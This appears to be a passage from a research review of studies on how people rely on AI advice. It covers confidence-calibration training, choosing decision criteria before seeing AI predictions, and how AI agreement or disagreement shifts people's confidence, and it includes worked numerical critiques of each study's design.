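If this person is overconfident and always states 95%, they will never switch when following the more confident party, so their accuracy stays at 75%, the same as without the AI. If training lowers their stated confidence to 75%, they will switch when the AI is at 90% and keep their answer when it is at 60%. Switching corrects 2.25 errors and adds 0.75 new ones where the AI is confident but wrong, which raises their final accuracy to 82.5%.

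In this example, under-reliance falls from 25% to 10%, but over-reliance rises from 25% to 40%. Combined with better initial answers, this could explain the pattern Ma and colleagues found, because both changes reduce under-reliance but have opposite effects on over-reliance. Real participants followed the rule much less strictly than this imaginary one, so the effects would be smaller.

Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for finding no change in over-reliance. They add that the training may not have improved confidence enough, and that confidence is only one of many things that influence reliance. A simpler possibility is that the training did change over-reliance, but by an amount this study was too small to detect. The AI gave wrong advice in only five of the 20 cases, so one different answer changes a person's over-reliance by 20 percentage points. Ma and colleagues calculated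 that they needed 90 participants, which is about right for detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. With the 117 they had, a difference half that size would reach significance only a little over a third of the time.

### Better calibration or more practice?

During the feedback session, the trained group practised the task and saw the true answers, as well as learning about its confidence. The session in the exercise study had 20 extra cases, and Ma and colleagues describe the same kind of session for the study with the AI. The control group had nothing comparable. Someone who has seen 20 profiles with their real incomes may have learned how much schooling or working hours matter, and would then answer better even if they had never thought about their confidence.

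Ma and colleagues attribute the better initial answers mainly to more careful thinking. To check this, they would have needed a third group that saw the same cases and the true answers but received no feedback on confidence. If that group had done as well as the trained group, practice would be the more likely explanation.

In the exercise study, people who argued against their own answers did better without seeing any true answers, so practice with answers can't explain every improvement. But Ma and colleagues didn't test that exercise with an AI. The exercise also makes people think longer about every case, so it would again be unclear whether the extra thought or the better confidence had helped.

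The small improvement from initial to final answers also counts against the idea that training works by helping people use advice, because trained people should then gain noticeably from seeing it. Ma and colleagues reply that it was hard to gain much from an AI that was slightly less accurate than the participants. This explanation is incomplete, because people can switch to the AI's answer in some cases and keep their own in others. In the example above, a person who switches in the right cases gains 7.5 points from an AI that is no more accurate than they are. The participants' and the AI's errors were probably not independent, which would shrink the possible gain, but it's hard to say by how much.

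Since both groups rated their confidence in every case, none of this bears on whether the act of rating helps.

### A second test of feedback training

Cau and Spano (2025) used the same task and closely followed the feedback exercise in *Beyond Awareness*. In their first study, 128 people predicted 20 incomes and received feedback after each one. Cau and Spano counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. By this standard, 116 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. With only 20 answers, chance alone would put roughly half of all perfectly calibrated people outside that range. But some would appear overconfident and others underconfident, so chance can't explain why nearly everyone was overconfident.

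In their second study, which is more important here, all 159 participants received the feedback training, including the summary at the end, and then predicted another 20 incomes. One group of 53 worked without AI, another used the answer-first procedure with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and a third used an AI that adapted how it presented its advice to each person's confidence during training.

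| Group | Accuracy during training | Accuracy afterwards | Overconfident during training | Overconfident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42 of 53 | 44 of 53 |
| Answer-first, with AI | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49 of 53 | 25 of 53 |
| Personalised AI | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49 of 53 | 34 of 53 |

The training alone seems to have achieved very little in the group without AI. People were told that they were overconfident and shown a chart as evidence, but just as many were overconfident afterwards. Cau and Spano found no improvement in this group's ECE either. They also cite an earlier experiment on calibration training by Martin and colleagues (not the Martin who wrote the radiology analysis), in which neither of two kinds of feedback reduced overconfidence.

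The groups with AI improved, but the AI's help is enough to explain that. Cau and Spano think these people became better calibrated mostly by agreeing with the AI and adopting confidence levels close to its own. Among the overconfident people in the answer-first group, over-reliance was 86% by the broad formula and under-reliance was 11%. They switched in 59% of disagreements, more than twice the rate in Ma and colleagues' trained group. People in the two studies used the advice quite differently after the same kind of training, so it is hard to predict how the training will affect reliance elsewhere.

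This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Cau and Spano had no untrained group. They compared people's performance during training with their performance on different cases afterwards. If the later cases were harder, they could have hidden a real improvement. People may also have learned from the first few rounds of feedback, which would raise their training scores and make any later gain look smaller.

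The choice of cases may also explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues tried to keep their cases representative of the income data, while Cau and Spano chose equal numbers of people above and below $50,000. Participants who learned from the feedback how common high incomes are could use that knowledge on a representative set but not on a balanced one. If this explains part of the disagreement, Ma and colleagues' participants may have benefited from learning about incomes rather than about themselves.

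Accuracy did not differ significantly between the personalised AI and the plain answer-first procedure. The personalised AI applied the same rule to most of its users, because 46 of the 53 were overconfident and more confident than the AI. These people saw the advice immediately when the AI was confident and had to answer first when it wasn't.

Cau and Spano also found that people high in need for cognition thought they had got 72% of the main task right, against 66% for those low in it, but the two groups' actual accuracy did not differ significantly. The high group also reported more positive emotions. People high in actively open-minded thinking, a tendency to take evidence against one's own beliefs seriously, were more accurate than those low in it (68% against 63%).

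Part of the reason may be that open-minded people accepted more advice. Among overconfident people who worked with an AI, those high in open-minded thinking agreed with it 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. They had lower under-reliance (11% vs. 20%) but higher over-reliance (86% vs. 74%), although the difference in over-reliance narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. When an AI is right three times in four, following more of its advice raises accuracy even if a person can't tell which advice is good.

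### People who overestimate their performance

People who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this effect with 249 people. Participants read short passages and answered logic questions with four options, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four questions out of six. After each batch of six, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

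In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score, including 46 of the 63 people in the lowest-scoring quarter but only 7 of the 63 in the highest. People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated accurately and 50% for people who underestimated. Accuracy was 45% for people who overestimated, 61% for those who estimated accurately and 72% for those who underestimated.

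He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to under-reliance. That may well be true, but their measure would produce some of this pattern anyway, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score and can turn an accurate estimate into an overestimate. For example, two people might each estimate that they got four answers right. One accepts a piece of good advice and does get four, so the estimate is accurate. The other rejects the same advice, gets three, and is classed as overestimating.

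Between the two batches, everyone answered four more questions with AI advice. A randomly chosen half then saw the correct answers, with an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. Within this tutorial group, He et al. looked at how people who had misjudged their score on the first batch did in the second.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated score (both groups below) | 1.67 questions | 1.14 questions |
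| Overestimated at first: final accuracy | 46% | 51% |
| Overestimated at first: accuracy after disagreement | 27% | 41% |
| Underestimated at first: final accuracy | 73% | 55% |
| Underestimated at first: accuracy after disagreement | 68% | 44% |

The tutorial appeared to make people's estimates more accurate, help those who had overestimated themselves and harm those who had underestimated themselves. The first group's gains in accuracy weren't significant at the stricter threshold that He and colleagues set to allow for several tests, but the second group's declines were. The researchers suggest that the underestimators may have become too sure of themselves, or may have lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes in the tutorial. The second explanation fits the data poorly, because the underestimators switched to the AI's answer about as often after the tutorial (48% of disagreements)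 as before it (47%).

Chance could produce the same pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. People who score unusually high are more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably score lower next time. The opposite is true of people who score unusually low. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of getting each question right, about the average accuracy in this experiment, and always estimates three out of six. The people who underestimated their score in the first batch would average 74% on it, and those who overestimated would average 29%. Both groups would average 57% in the second batch. Their average error in estimating would fall from 1.41 questions to 0.99, a drop of 30%, which is close to the 32% that He and colleagues observed.

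Comparing everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and there was no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between them in the second batch. He and colleagues think the benefit to some people may have cancelled out the harm to others. This is possible, but testing it would require comparing overestimators who had the tutorial with overestimators who didn't, and doing the same for underestimators. The experiment included all four groups, and the data are public, so someone could still make these comparisons.

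## Choosing decision criteria before seeing the AI's advice

A person who commits to decision criteria states which factors should count before deciding the case. Suppose a loan officer writes down that income and repayment history should count, but doesn't yet decide whether to approve the loan. If the AI then recommends rejection, the officer has no earlier answer to defend, but can't easily claim that the applicant's frequent changes of address mattered all along.

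Criteria can also save work, because the officer can set them once for hundreds of files, while the answer-first procedure requires a judgment on every file. But the criteria then have to suit applicants the officer hasn't seen.

### Features, weights and rules for following the AI

Suppose a tutor has to predict, with an AI's help, whether a student will pass a final exam. The student scored 45% on the midterm, studies ten hours a week and has missed six classes.

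The least demanding commitment is to choose which features to consider. The tutor might decide to consider the midterm score and study time but not absences. This excludes some reasons but doesn't settle the answer, because the low score suggests a fail and the long hours suggest a pass.

The tutor could also set weights and thresholds. They might give one point for a midterm score of at least 50%, two points for at least eight hours of study a week and one point for missing fewer than five classes, and predict a pass for anyone with two points or more. This student gets two points, all from study time, so the tutor would predict a pass. Because these criteria imply an answer for every student, a researcher could treat that as the initial answer and calculate a switch fraction from it, although people may be less attached to an answer from a points system than to one they chose themselves.

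A rule for following the AI is a different kind of commitment because it concerns the adviser rather than the student. The tutor might decide to accept the AI's prediction whenever its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise keep their own. If the tutor predicts a pass and the AI predicts a fail, the final answer is a fail when the AI's confidence is 85% and a pass when it is 65%.

### Hiring criteria chosen in advance

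The best-known evidence that it matters when people choose their criteria comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants evaluated men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants redefined what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex had, rather than seeing the male and female applicants as having different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

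People could treat AI advice in the same way. A tutor who first sees that the AI predicts a student will fail may decide that the student's six absences are a serious warning. If the AI had predicted a pass, the same tutor might have decided that ten hours of study made up for the absences. Either way, the tutor has a plausible reason to agree, and the AI's prediction seems better supported than it is. Choosing criteria in advance would make it harder to fit the reasons to the prediction.

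However, participants in the hiring experiments had no good reason to let the applicant's sex affect their decision, whereas an AI's prediction is evidence. If the AI learned from thousands of students that absences predict failure, a tutor who refuses to reconsider their criteria ignores that information. Fixed criteria could therefore reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, as an initial answer can. The hiring experiments couldn't reveal this drawback because participants lost no useful information by ignoring the applicant's sex.

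### An AI that fits the person's criteria

Tsuchiya and Baba (2025), in *The Effect of Presetting Decision-Making Criteria by Humans on AI Reliance*, tested a procedure in which the AI's prediction depends on the criteria a person chooses. They wanted an alternative to the answer-first procedure, in which people make a prediction before seeing any advice. They argue that predicting first is a heavy burden in complex work and that people may end up relying on the AI without analysing the case properly, whereas choosing features is less demanding.

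The procedure depends on what researchers call a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It is a group of models that are about equally accurate but reach their predictions in different ways. If $L(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model of the type $F$ under consideration, the set contains

$$\{\,f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

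where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the designer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong about 19% of students and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong about at most 20% belongs to the set. One might rely mainly on midterm scores and another on study time and absences.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants predicted students' grades from their profiles. They first selected the features they considered important, and the AI then showed the prediction of a model from the set that fitted those features. Participants then repeated this with other criteria so that they could consider several predictions before giving a final answer.

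People relied on the AI more appropriately than with a conventional method. The paper's abstract includes no sample size, effect size or formula for reliance. It also doesn't specify whether people using the conventional method accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion, or answered before seeing it. If they accepted or rejected the suggestion, the result doesn't show that choosing criteria works better than answering first.

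It is also unclear which part of the procedure would have helped. People thought about which features mattered, saw a prediction that fitted their choice, and saw how the prediction changed with other criteria. Seeing the prediction change could be valuable even if the other two parts did nothing. For example, two models might each be right for 80 of 100 students but disagree on 20. Each student either passes or fails, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Because the models are equally accurate overall, each is right for 10 of those 20 students. Of the other 80, both models are right for 70 and wrong for 10. A prediction therefore has an 87.5% chance of being right when the models agree, but only a 50% chance when they disagree.

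A tutor can tell these situations apart by trying both sets of criteria, but not by seeing only the prediction that fits their own. A tutor who would be right about 14 of the 20 students on whom the models differ can use their own judgment for those students and follow the models for the rest. The tutor then gets 70 + 14 = 84 right, four more than either model alone. But the tutor could do the same if the screen displayed both predictions without asking about criteria. To find out whether choosing criteria helps, researchers would need a control group that sees the same range of predictions without choosing anything.

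Choosing features also can't make the AI much more accurate, because every model in the set has nearly the same accuracy. Any improvement has to come from how people use the predictions. *Navigating Model Multiplicity in Interactive AI Systems* argues that having several models benefits the user only if the interface combines their outputs coherently and transparently.

### Hypotheses or commitments?

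Tsuchiya and Baba call the chosen criteria hypotheses, which is a better word than commitments. In the hiring experiment, participants chose their criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. In the grade experiment, participants could choose new criteria after seeing a prediction, so only their first choice came before any advice. After that, they could select features based on the prediction those features produced.

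A tutor who expects a student to pass might try different criteria until a model predicts a pass. For the 20 students on whom the two models differ, this always works, and it would work equally well if the tutor expected a fail. The tutor may still feel that a model with 80% accuracy supports their view. If they are right about 70% of these students and treat the model as an independent second opinion, they will conclude that they have about a 90% chance of being right, when the chance is still 70%.

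In this example, the search harms the tutor's confidence but not their accuracy, because their own judgment was better than a coin toss. If the tutor instead overrates hard-working students and is right about only 8 of the 20, they get 78 right overall, fewer than either model alone. A designer could remove much of the temptation by having people choose all their sets of criteria before showing them all the predictions together.

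A person who keeps to one set of criteria faces a different risk: the AI that best fits those criteria will tend to share the person's blind spots, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of selection by searching a set of similarly accurate models for the one whose explanations agree best with a stakeholder's view. This may be useful when conflicting explanations stop people from adopting an AI at all, but people who use an AI to check their judgment need it to disagree when they are wrong.

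### Does a matching explanation make people agree more?

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested whether people agree more with an AI that appears to share their criteria. Their 167 participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers estimated each person's criteria from these decisions. Participants then made 50 more decisions with the answer-first procedure. The AI's predictions were always the original ones, but the researchers altered the explanations by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's:

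$$\text{criteria shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{AI's criteria} + \alpha\times\text{person's criteria}$$

The explanation reflected the AI's own criteria when $\alpha$ was 0 and only the participant's when $\alpha$ was 1. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels of $\alpha$, in random order, and didn't know about the alteration until afterwards.

When people predicted incomes, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75. When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, agreement rose even at 0.25. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it.

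Yang and colleagues measured agreement, which can be right or wrong, so the increase isn't necessarily over-reliance. But it can't have come from better advice, because the predictions were the same. People accepted more of them because the stated reasons resembled their own, even when those reasons had little to do with how the AI had reached its prediction. In Tsuchiya and Baba's procedure, the model fits the features the person chose, so the explanation would reflect how the model reached its prediction. Familiar reasons could still make that prediction more persuasive.

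Participants in this experiment never stated their criteria, so it shows the effect of matching criteria, not of committing to them. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing both together. In its first experiment, 118 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw the AI's prediction beside each review, with the words that contributed most to that prediction highlighted.

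Before this task, one group read ten other reviews and wrote down the words they considered important. A second group saw the AI's highlighted words in the same reviews and marked which ones they agreed with. The system used each person's choices to predict which highlighted words they would find relevant in new reviews, and greyed out the rest. A control group gave no input and saw the original highlights.

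The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or in over-reliance by the broad formula (p = 0.06). The people who had written down their own words, which was the procedure closest to stating criteria in advance, tended to have the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance.

One possible reason is that their lists were short and one-sided. They named an average of 11.1 different words, while people who reacted to the AI's highlights endorsed 51.9. None of the ten words they named most often pointed to a negative film review. Few people thought to list "annoying" or "waste", though both are obvious signs of one. Because of these gaps, the system sometimes left irrelevant words such as "this" highlighted and greyed out useful ones such as "best". An AI that takes people's stated criteria literally may discard evidence they would have used if they had seen it.

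Compared with the control group, both groups that gave input still found the AI more useful and the task more mentally demanding. Designers who rely on satisfaction surveys could easily conclude that stating criteria had improved decisions.

In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues had another 161 people judge reviews without giving any input. For some of them, the system greyed out words based on the majority view among people who had reacted to the AI's highlights in the first experiment. This worked much better on randomly chosen reviews. Lai and colleagues report the first three rows of the table, and the fourth follows from them because the AI was right about exactly half of the reviews.

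| Outcome, random reviews | Original highlights | Highlights fitted to other people's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance, broad | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Under-reliance, broad | 6.4% | 4.9% |

When Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 20 fixed reviews from the first experiment, other people's criteria made no significant difference either. The choice of reviews therefore explains the disappointing first result at least as well as the idea that other people's criteria work better than one's own.

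The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use, because Lai and colleagues deliberately included many reviews that the AI got wrong. The AI was normally right 85.2% of the time. If people followed its right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

Fitting the explanation to human criteria lowered agreement with the AI in Lai and colleagues' experiment but raised it in Yang and colleagues' experiment, probably because it made the AI's mistakes easier to notice in the first and harder to notice in the second. Lai and colleagues' system only removed highlights, many of them on meaningless words that happened to support a wrong prediction. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Yang and colleagues left the prediction as it was but replaced the AI's reasons with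 ones the person would find convincing.

### Criteria that change as people see cases

The short lists in the film-review experiment suggest that people don't know all their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this more directly in developers who use language models in commercial products and need to check the models' output. Checking thousands of outputs by hand is impractical, so developers write criteria, such as "the response is concise", and have a program or another language model apply them.

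The researchers built a tool, EvalGen, to help with this. Users can write their own criteria, edit criteria that a language model suggests, or grade at least five outputs before choosing any criteria. The tool then generates several tests for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those grades.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who graded AI outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Even people who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some changed earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria for such a task before looking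 at outputs.

This is strong wording for a qualitative study of nine people, but the observation is plausible. Someone may not think of banning apologies until a model has apologised three times in one reply. We can't tell from the study whether the later criteria were better, because it had no independent standard of good output. Without one, it couldn't distinguish people who had learned something from people who were making excuses for an output they liked.

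Uhlmann and Cohen's participants also changed their criteria to suit the applicants they were judging, and that change caused the discrimination. The two findings are compatible because the practitioners learned from the outputs they had to judge, while the participants in the hiring experiments adjusted the job criteria to fit a conclusion they already favoured. This suggests letting people revise their criteria on practice cases without AI advice, then fixing the criteria before the advice appears. The tutor would read twenty old student files, decide what to look for, and only then see predictions for new students. Neither study tested this sequence, and it wouldn't help with kinds of cases that the practice files didn't include.

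Another way to deal with incomplete criteria is to let people and the AI discuss them. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation (2024)* presents a system for this that uses a language model, with graduate admissions as the example. As *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself (2025)* describes it, the person and the AI both present their views, then discuss the individual features they disagree on until the person reaches a final decision. The AI can change its suggestion during the discussion.

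Discussing a decision feature by feature makes a disagreement more informative. With the usual answer-first procedure, an admissions officer learns only that the AI would reject an applicant they would accept. If both have assessed each feature, the officer might find that they agree with the AI about the grades and recommendation letters but disagree about how much research experience matters. The officer can then consider whether they have information about this applicant's research that the AI lacks.

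An exploratory study of the system indicated that it could improve the accuracy of decisions and make reliance more appropriate. But the system combines a prior view of each feature, a conversation and an AI that updates its advice, so any benefit could come from the conversation alone. The AI could also withdraw a useful warning if the officer is confident but wrong.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* proposes that the AI extend the person's own reasoning instead of presenting a rival view. People would probably find this easier to work with, but it gives the AI less opportunity to point out that the reasoning started from the wrong criteria. A model chosen to fit those criteria carries the same risk.

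### Fixing a rule for when to follow the AI

A rule for when to follow the AI avoids some of these problems because the person doesn't have to list everything that matters about a case. It could also improve accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the AI gave half its answers with high confidence (90% right) and half with low confidence (60% right). Someone who is right in 70% of both kinds of case would score 70% alone, 75% by always following the AI, and 80% by following it only when its confidence was high.

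To set this rule, they need to know only their average accuracy, which they can estimate from past cases. They don't need to judge how likely they are to be right about each new case, which people seem to find hard to learn. But the rule depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If the AI were right in 60% of its high-confidence cases, the rule would give 65% accuracy, which is worse than working alone.

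The rule also leaves out anything the person knows that the AI doesn't. If the AI predicts a fail with 90% confidence mainly because of the midterm score, and the tutor knows that the student had a fever during the exam, following the rule would be a mistake. But if the tutor can make an exception whenever a prediction seems wrong, they are deciding case by case again. One compromise would be to allow exceptions only for facts that the AI didn't have, and to require the tutor to write those facts down.

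There is very little evidence about whether people would choose sensible rules or keep to them. The experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba, Lai and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues dealt with features and did not bind participants to a threshold or a rule for following the AI. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus and Cau and Spano's personalised AI came closer to testing this because both applied a fixed rule based on the AI's confidence, but the researchers wrote the rule. A direct test would have participants write their own rules, then randomly assign half of them to an interface that applies their rule automatically and leave the rest free to ignore theirs.

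## What the AI's advice does to confidence afterwards

People often become more confident in their answers after seeing an AI's advice. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on how much the advice improved their accuracy, and in which cases.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 cases. Before seeing the AI's advice, the officer gets 70 right with an average confidence of 75%. Afterwards, the officer gets 75 right with an average confidence of 90%. The officer becomes more accurate but also more overconfident, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 15. Confidence ratings collected only at the end would show the 15-point gap, but not that 10 of those points appeared after the advice.

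With two ratings for every case, researchers can also see which answers the officer became more confident in. If the officer ends up 95% sure of the 75 right answers and 75% sure of the 25 wrong ones, average confidence is 90%, and the officer's ratings help identify which answers to check. The average is also 90% if the officer is 88% sure of the right answers and 96% sure of the wrong ones, but the officer is then more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

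Some change in confidence is justified. In the earlier income example, a participant with a well-founded confidence of 70% should switch when the AI disagrees, but be only 63% sure of the new answer. If the AI agrees, the participant should become about 90% sure of the original answer. Disagreement should therefore lower the participant's confidence, even though the new answer is more likely to be correct than the old one.

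### When the AI agrees

Agreement between adviser and user has been studied less than disagreement, because strict measures of reliance leave it out. Those measures can therefore miss a rise in confidence. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) found in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that when a good adviser largely agreed with people's initial estimates, the estimates and their accuracy barely changed, but confidence rose significantly.

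Someone might estimate that two cities are 400 km apart and be 70% sure of being within 50 km. An adviser says 410 km. The person moves to 402 km and is now 90% sure of being within 50 km. The weight of advice is only 0.2, which suggests the person mostly ignored the advice, even though it made them much more confident. Soll and colleagues therefore propose a measure that also counts changes in the probabilities people give to other possible answers. They warn that because most people are already overconfident, agreement from a good adviser can make their overconfidence worse.

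A rise in confidence can still be justified when accuracy doesn't rise. When the AI agrees with an answer and the person keeps it, accuracy stays the same, but the agreement is evidence that the answer was right. This evidence is weaker if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a person always states 80% confidence on two-option questions but is right only 65% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the person treats the AI as an independent second opinion and updates correctly on that assumption. The table covers only the cases where the AI agrees with the person's answer.

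| | Independent errors | More shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI agrees, out of 100 | 59 | 75 |
| Share of those answers that are right | 88% | 80% |
| Stated confidence before the advice | 80% | 80% |
| Stated confidence after the advice | 94% | 94% |
| Overconfidence after the advice | 6 points | 14 points |

If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person goes from slightly underconfident on these cases to slightly overconfident. Their confidence goes from exactly right to 14 points too high if they and the AI share more mistakes. They couldn't tell from the screen which situation they were in.

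### When the AI disagrees

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied confidence after disagreements with a language model. They recruited 400 people and analysed data from 397. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with five options each, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered and rated their confidence again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

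Each person also received one of four versions of the advice, assigned at random. One was plain, another ended with a reminder to verify the information, and a third highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth gave the reasoning but left people to work out the recommended answer themselves.

The percentages in the table cover only logic questions on which the initial answer differed from the advice. Over-reliance is how often people switched to the advice when it was wrong, including when their initial answer was also wrong. Under-reliance is how often they didn't switch when the advice was right.

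| Version of the advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Rise in confidence on the logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | no significant difference between right and wrong decisions |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | among people who switched, smaller when the advice was wrong (p = 0.04) |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | larger after wrong decisions (p = 0.03) |
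| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | no significant difference between right and wrong decisions |

Across all four versions combined, people gained more confidence on the logic questions when they over-relied or under-relied than when they relied appropriately (p = 0.02). On the jar estimates, the only significant difference was in the group that had to work out the answer, whose confidence rose more after right decisions.

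Switching to the model's answer could explain at least part of the logic result, in which people seemed to become surer when they were wrong. Bo and colleagues note that confidence tended to rise more when people adopted the model's answer. Wrong decisions probably included more of these switches than right decisions did, because people who already have the right answer can switch only to a wrong one.

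Suppose 40 of 100 disagreements involve right advice and 60 involve wrong advice, and people switch at the rates seen with plain advice. Switches then make up 71% of the wrong decisions and 50% of the right ones. If every switch adds one point of confidence and keeping an answer adds nothing, confidence rises by an average of 0.71 points after wrong decisions and 0.50 after right ones, even though switching adds the same confidence whether the advice was right or wrong.

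Comparing only people who switched avoids this problem. The only significant difference in that comparison was the favourable one in the group with the reminder. So the evidence that people gain confidence from adopting an AI's answer, right or wrong, is stronger than the evidence that they gain more confidence when that answer is wrong.

The results also do not yet show that the reminder improves confidence. Bo and colleagues compared confidence in right and wrong decisions within each version, and a significant result for the reminder but not for plain advice doesn't show that the two versions differ. Of the 16 such comparisons they made across the two tasks, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

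Designers have reason to be cautious about the highlighting. People who saw it agreed less than the plain-advice group that the advice had made them more confident, yet they were the only group whose confidence rose significantly more after wrong decisions than after right ones. Their general doubt about the AI didn't help them recognize which answers to doubt.

### People who choose to ask

Outside experiments, people often decide for themselves whether to consult an AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two studies, only one of which gave people this choice.

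In Study 1, 200 people wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could press a button to see a plan from GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events. The odds that someone asked for GPT-4's plan were about five times as high when their confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a fifth as high when their self-confidence was one standard deviation higher.

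People's confidence in both the AI and themselves generally rose after the task. Confidence in the AI rose more among people who had asked for its plan, while self-confidence rose more among people who had declined. But the two groups differed from the start. Someone who declines help planning a dinner party may have hosted dozens, and would probably have felt surer after writing the plan even if no help had been offered.

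The study also found that confidence tracked performance less well among people who asked for AI advice, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advice disrupts people's insight into how well they are doing. They measured performance by how many steps of a model plan each person included. Among people who declined advice, one standard deviation more self-confidence was associated with including about two percentage points more of the steps, though the confidence interval included zero (−1.8 to 6.0). Among people who asked, it was associated with including about two points fewer (−3.5 to −0.4).

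However, this analysis used the self-confidence that people stated before seeing the AI's advice on each event, so the advice on that event can't have distorted it, though advice on earlier events might have. The advice did change the plans. Less confident people copied more of the AI's very detailed text and so submitted more complete plans. A poor planner who gives a low rating and then copies a good plan has judged their own ability correctly.

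In Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to see the AI's plans for the second and third events or to work alone throughout. Seeing the plans raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is causal because the assignment was random.

The paper also concludes that the advice boosted self-confidence, but its results don't support a general boost. For people with average self-confidence beforehand, the advice made no difference (p = 0.999). Later self-confidence followed earlier self-confidence less closely with advice than without it (p = 0.042), which narrowed the differences between people. Someone who started one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, and someone who started one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower.

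People who copied more of the AI's plan reported more self-confidence afterwards, but they chose how much to copy, so, as in Study 1, this doesn't show that copying raised their confidence. The weaker link between confidence and performance didn't reappear when the researchers decided who saw the advice (p = 0.154). The advice also didn't affect self-confidence before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

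Neither study can show whether people became overconfident in the sense of the loan example, because a rating of 6 out of 7 for "planning this event" isn't a probability and could refer to either the person's skill or the finished plan. There was good reason for caution about the plans, though. In Study 2, the researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from the AI's version, and people who saw it included 18% of these steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone.

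### Confidence drifts towards the AI's

The 270 participants in *As Confidence Aligns* stated their confidence as a percentage, so their ratings can be compared with their accuracy. Each made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%.

While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to that figure. They rated each case before seeing the AI's advice on it, so they must have carried something over from earlier cases. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. When they later worked without the AI, the gap widened slightly but remained smaller than at the start.

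A randomly chosen half of the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the last stage the gap between the two no longer differed significantly from its starting size. Without this feedback, the gap stayed nearly as small as it had been with the AI. It made no clear difference whether people used the AI as an adviser, had a program pick the answer given with more confidence, or watched the AI decide.

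This shift in confidence made most participants' calibration worse. They were right 64% of the time without help, and their accuracy didn't improve. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their own accuracy. The same shift would help someone who was 95% sure and right 64% of the time, but only 25 people were both overconfident and more confident than the AI.

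Without a group that never saw the AI, we can't be sure that the AI caused the change. Most people started below 80%, so anything that raised confidence, including practice, would have brought them closer to the AI. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but point out that some people who started above 80% came down. But a few would come down by chance, since people with unusually high averages in one stage tend to have lower ones in the next. A better test would be to randomly assign people to an AI that displays an average confidence of 65% or 95% and see whether the two groups' own confidence diverges.

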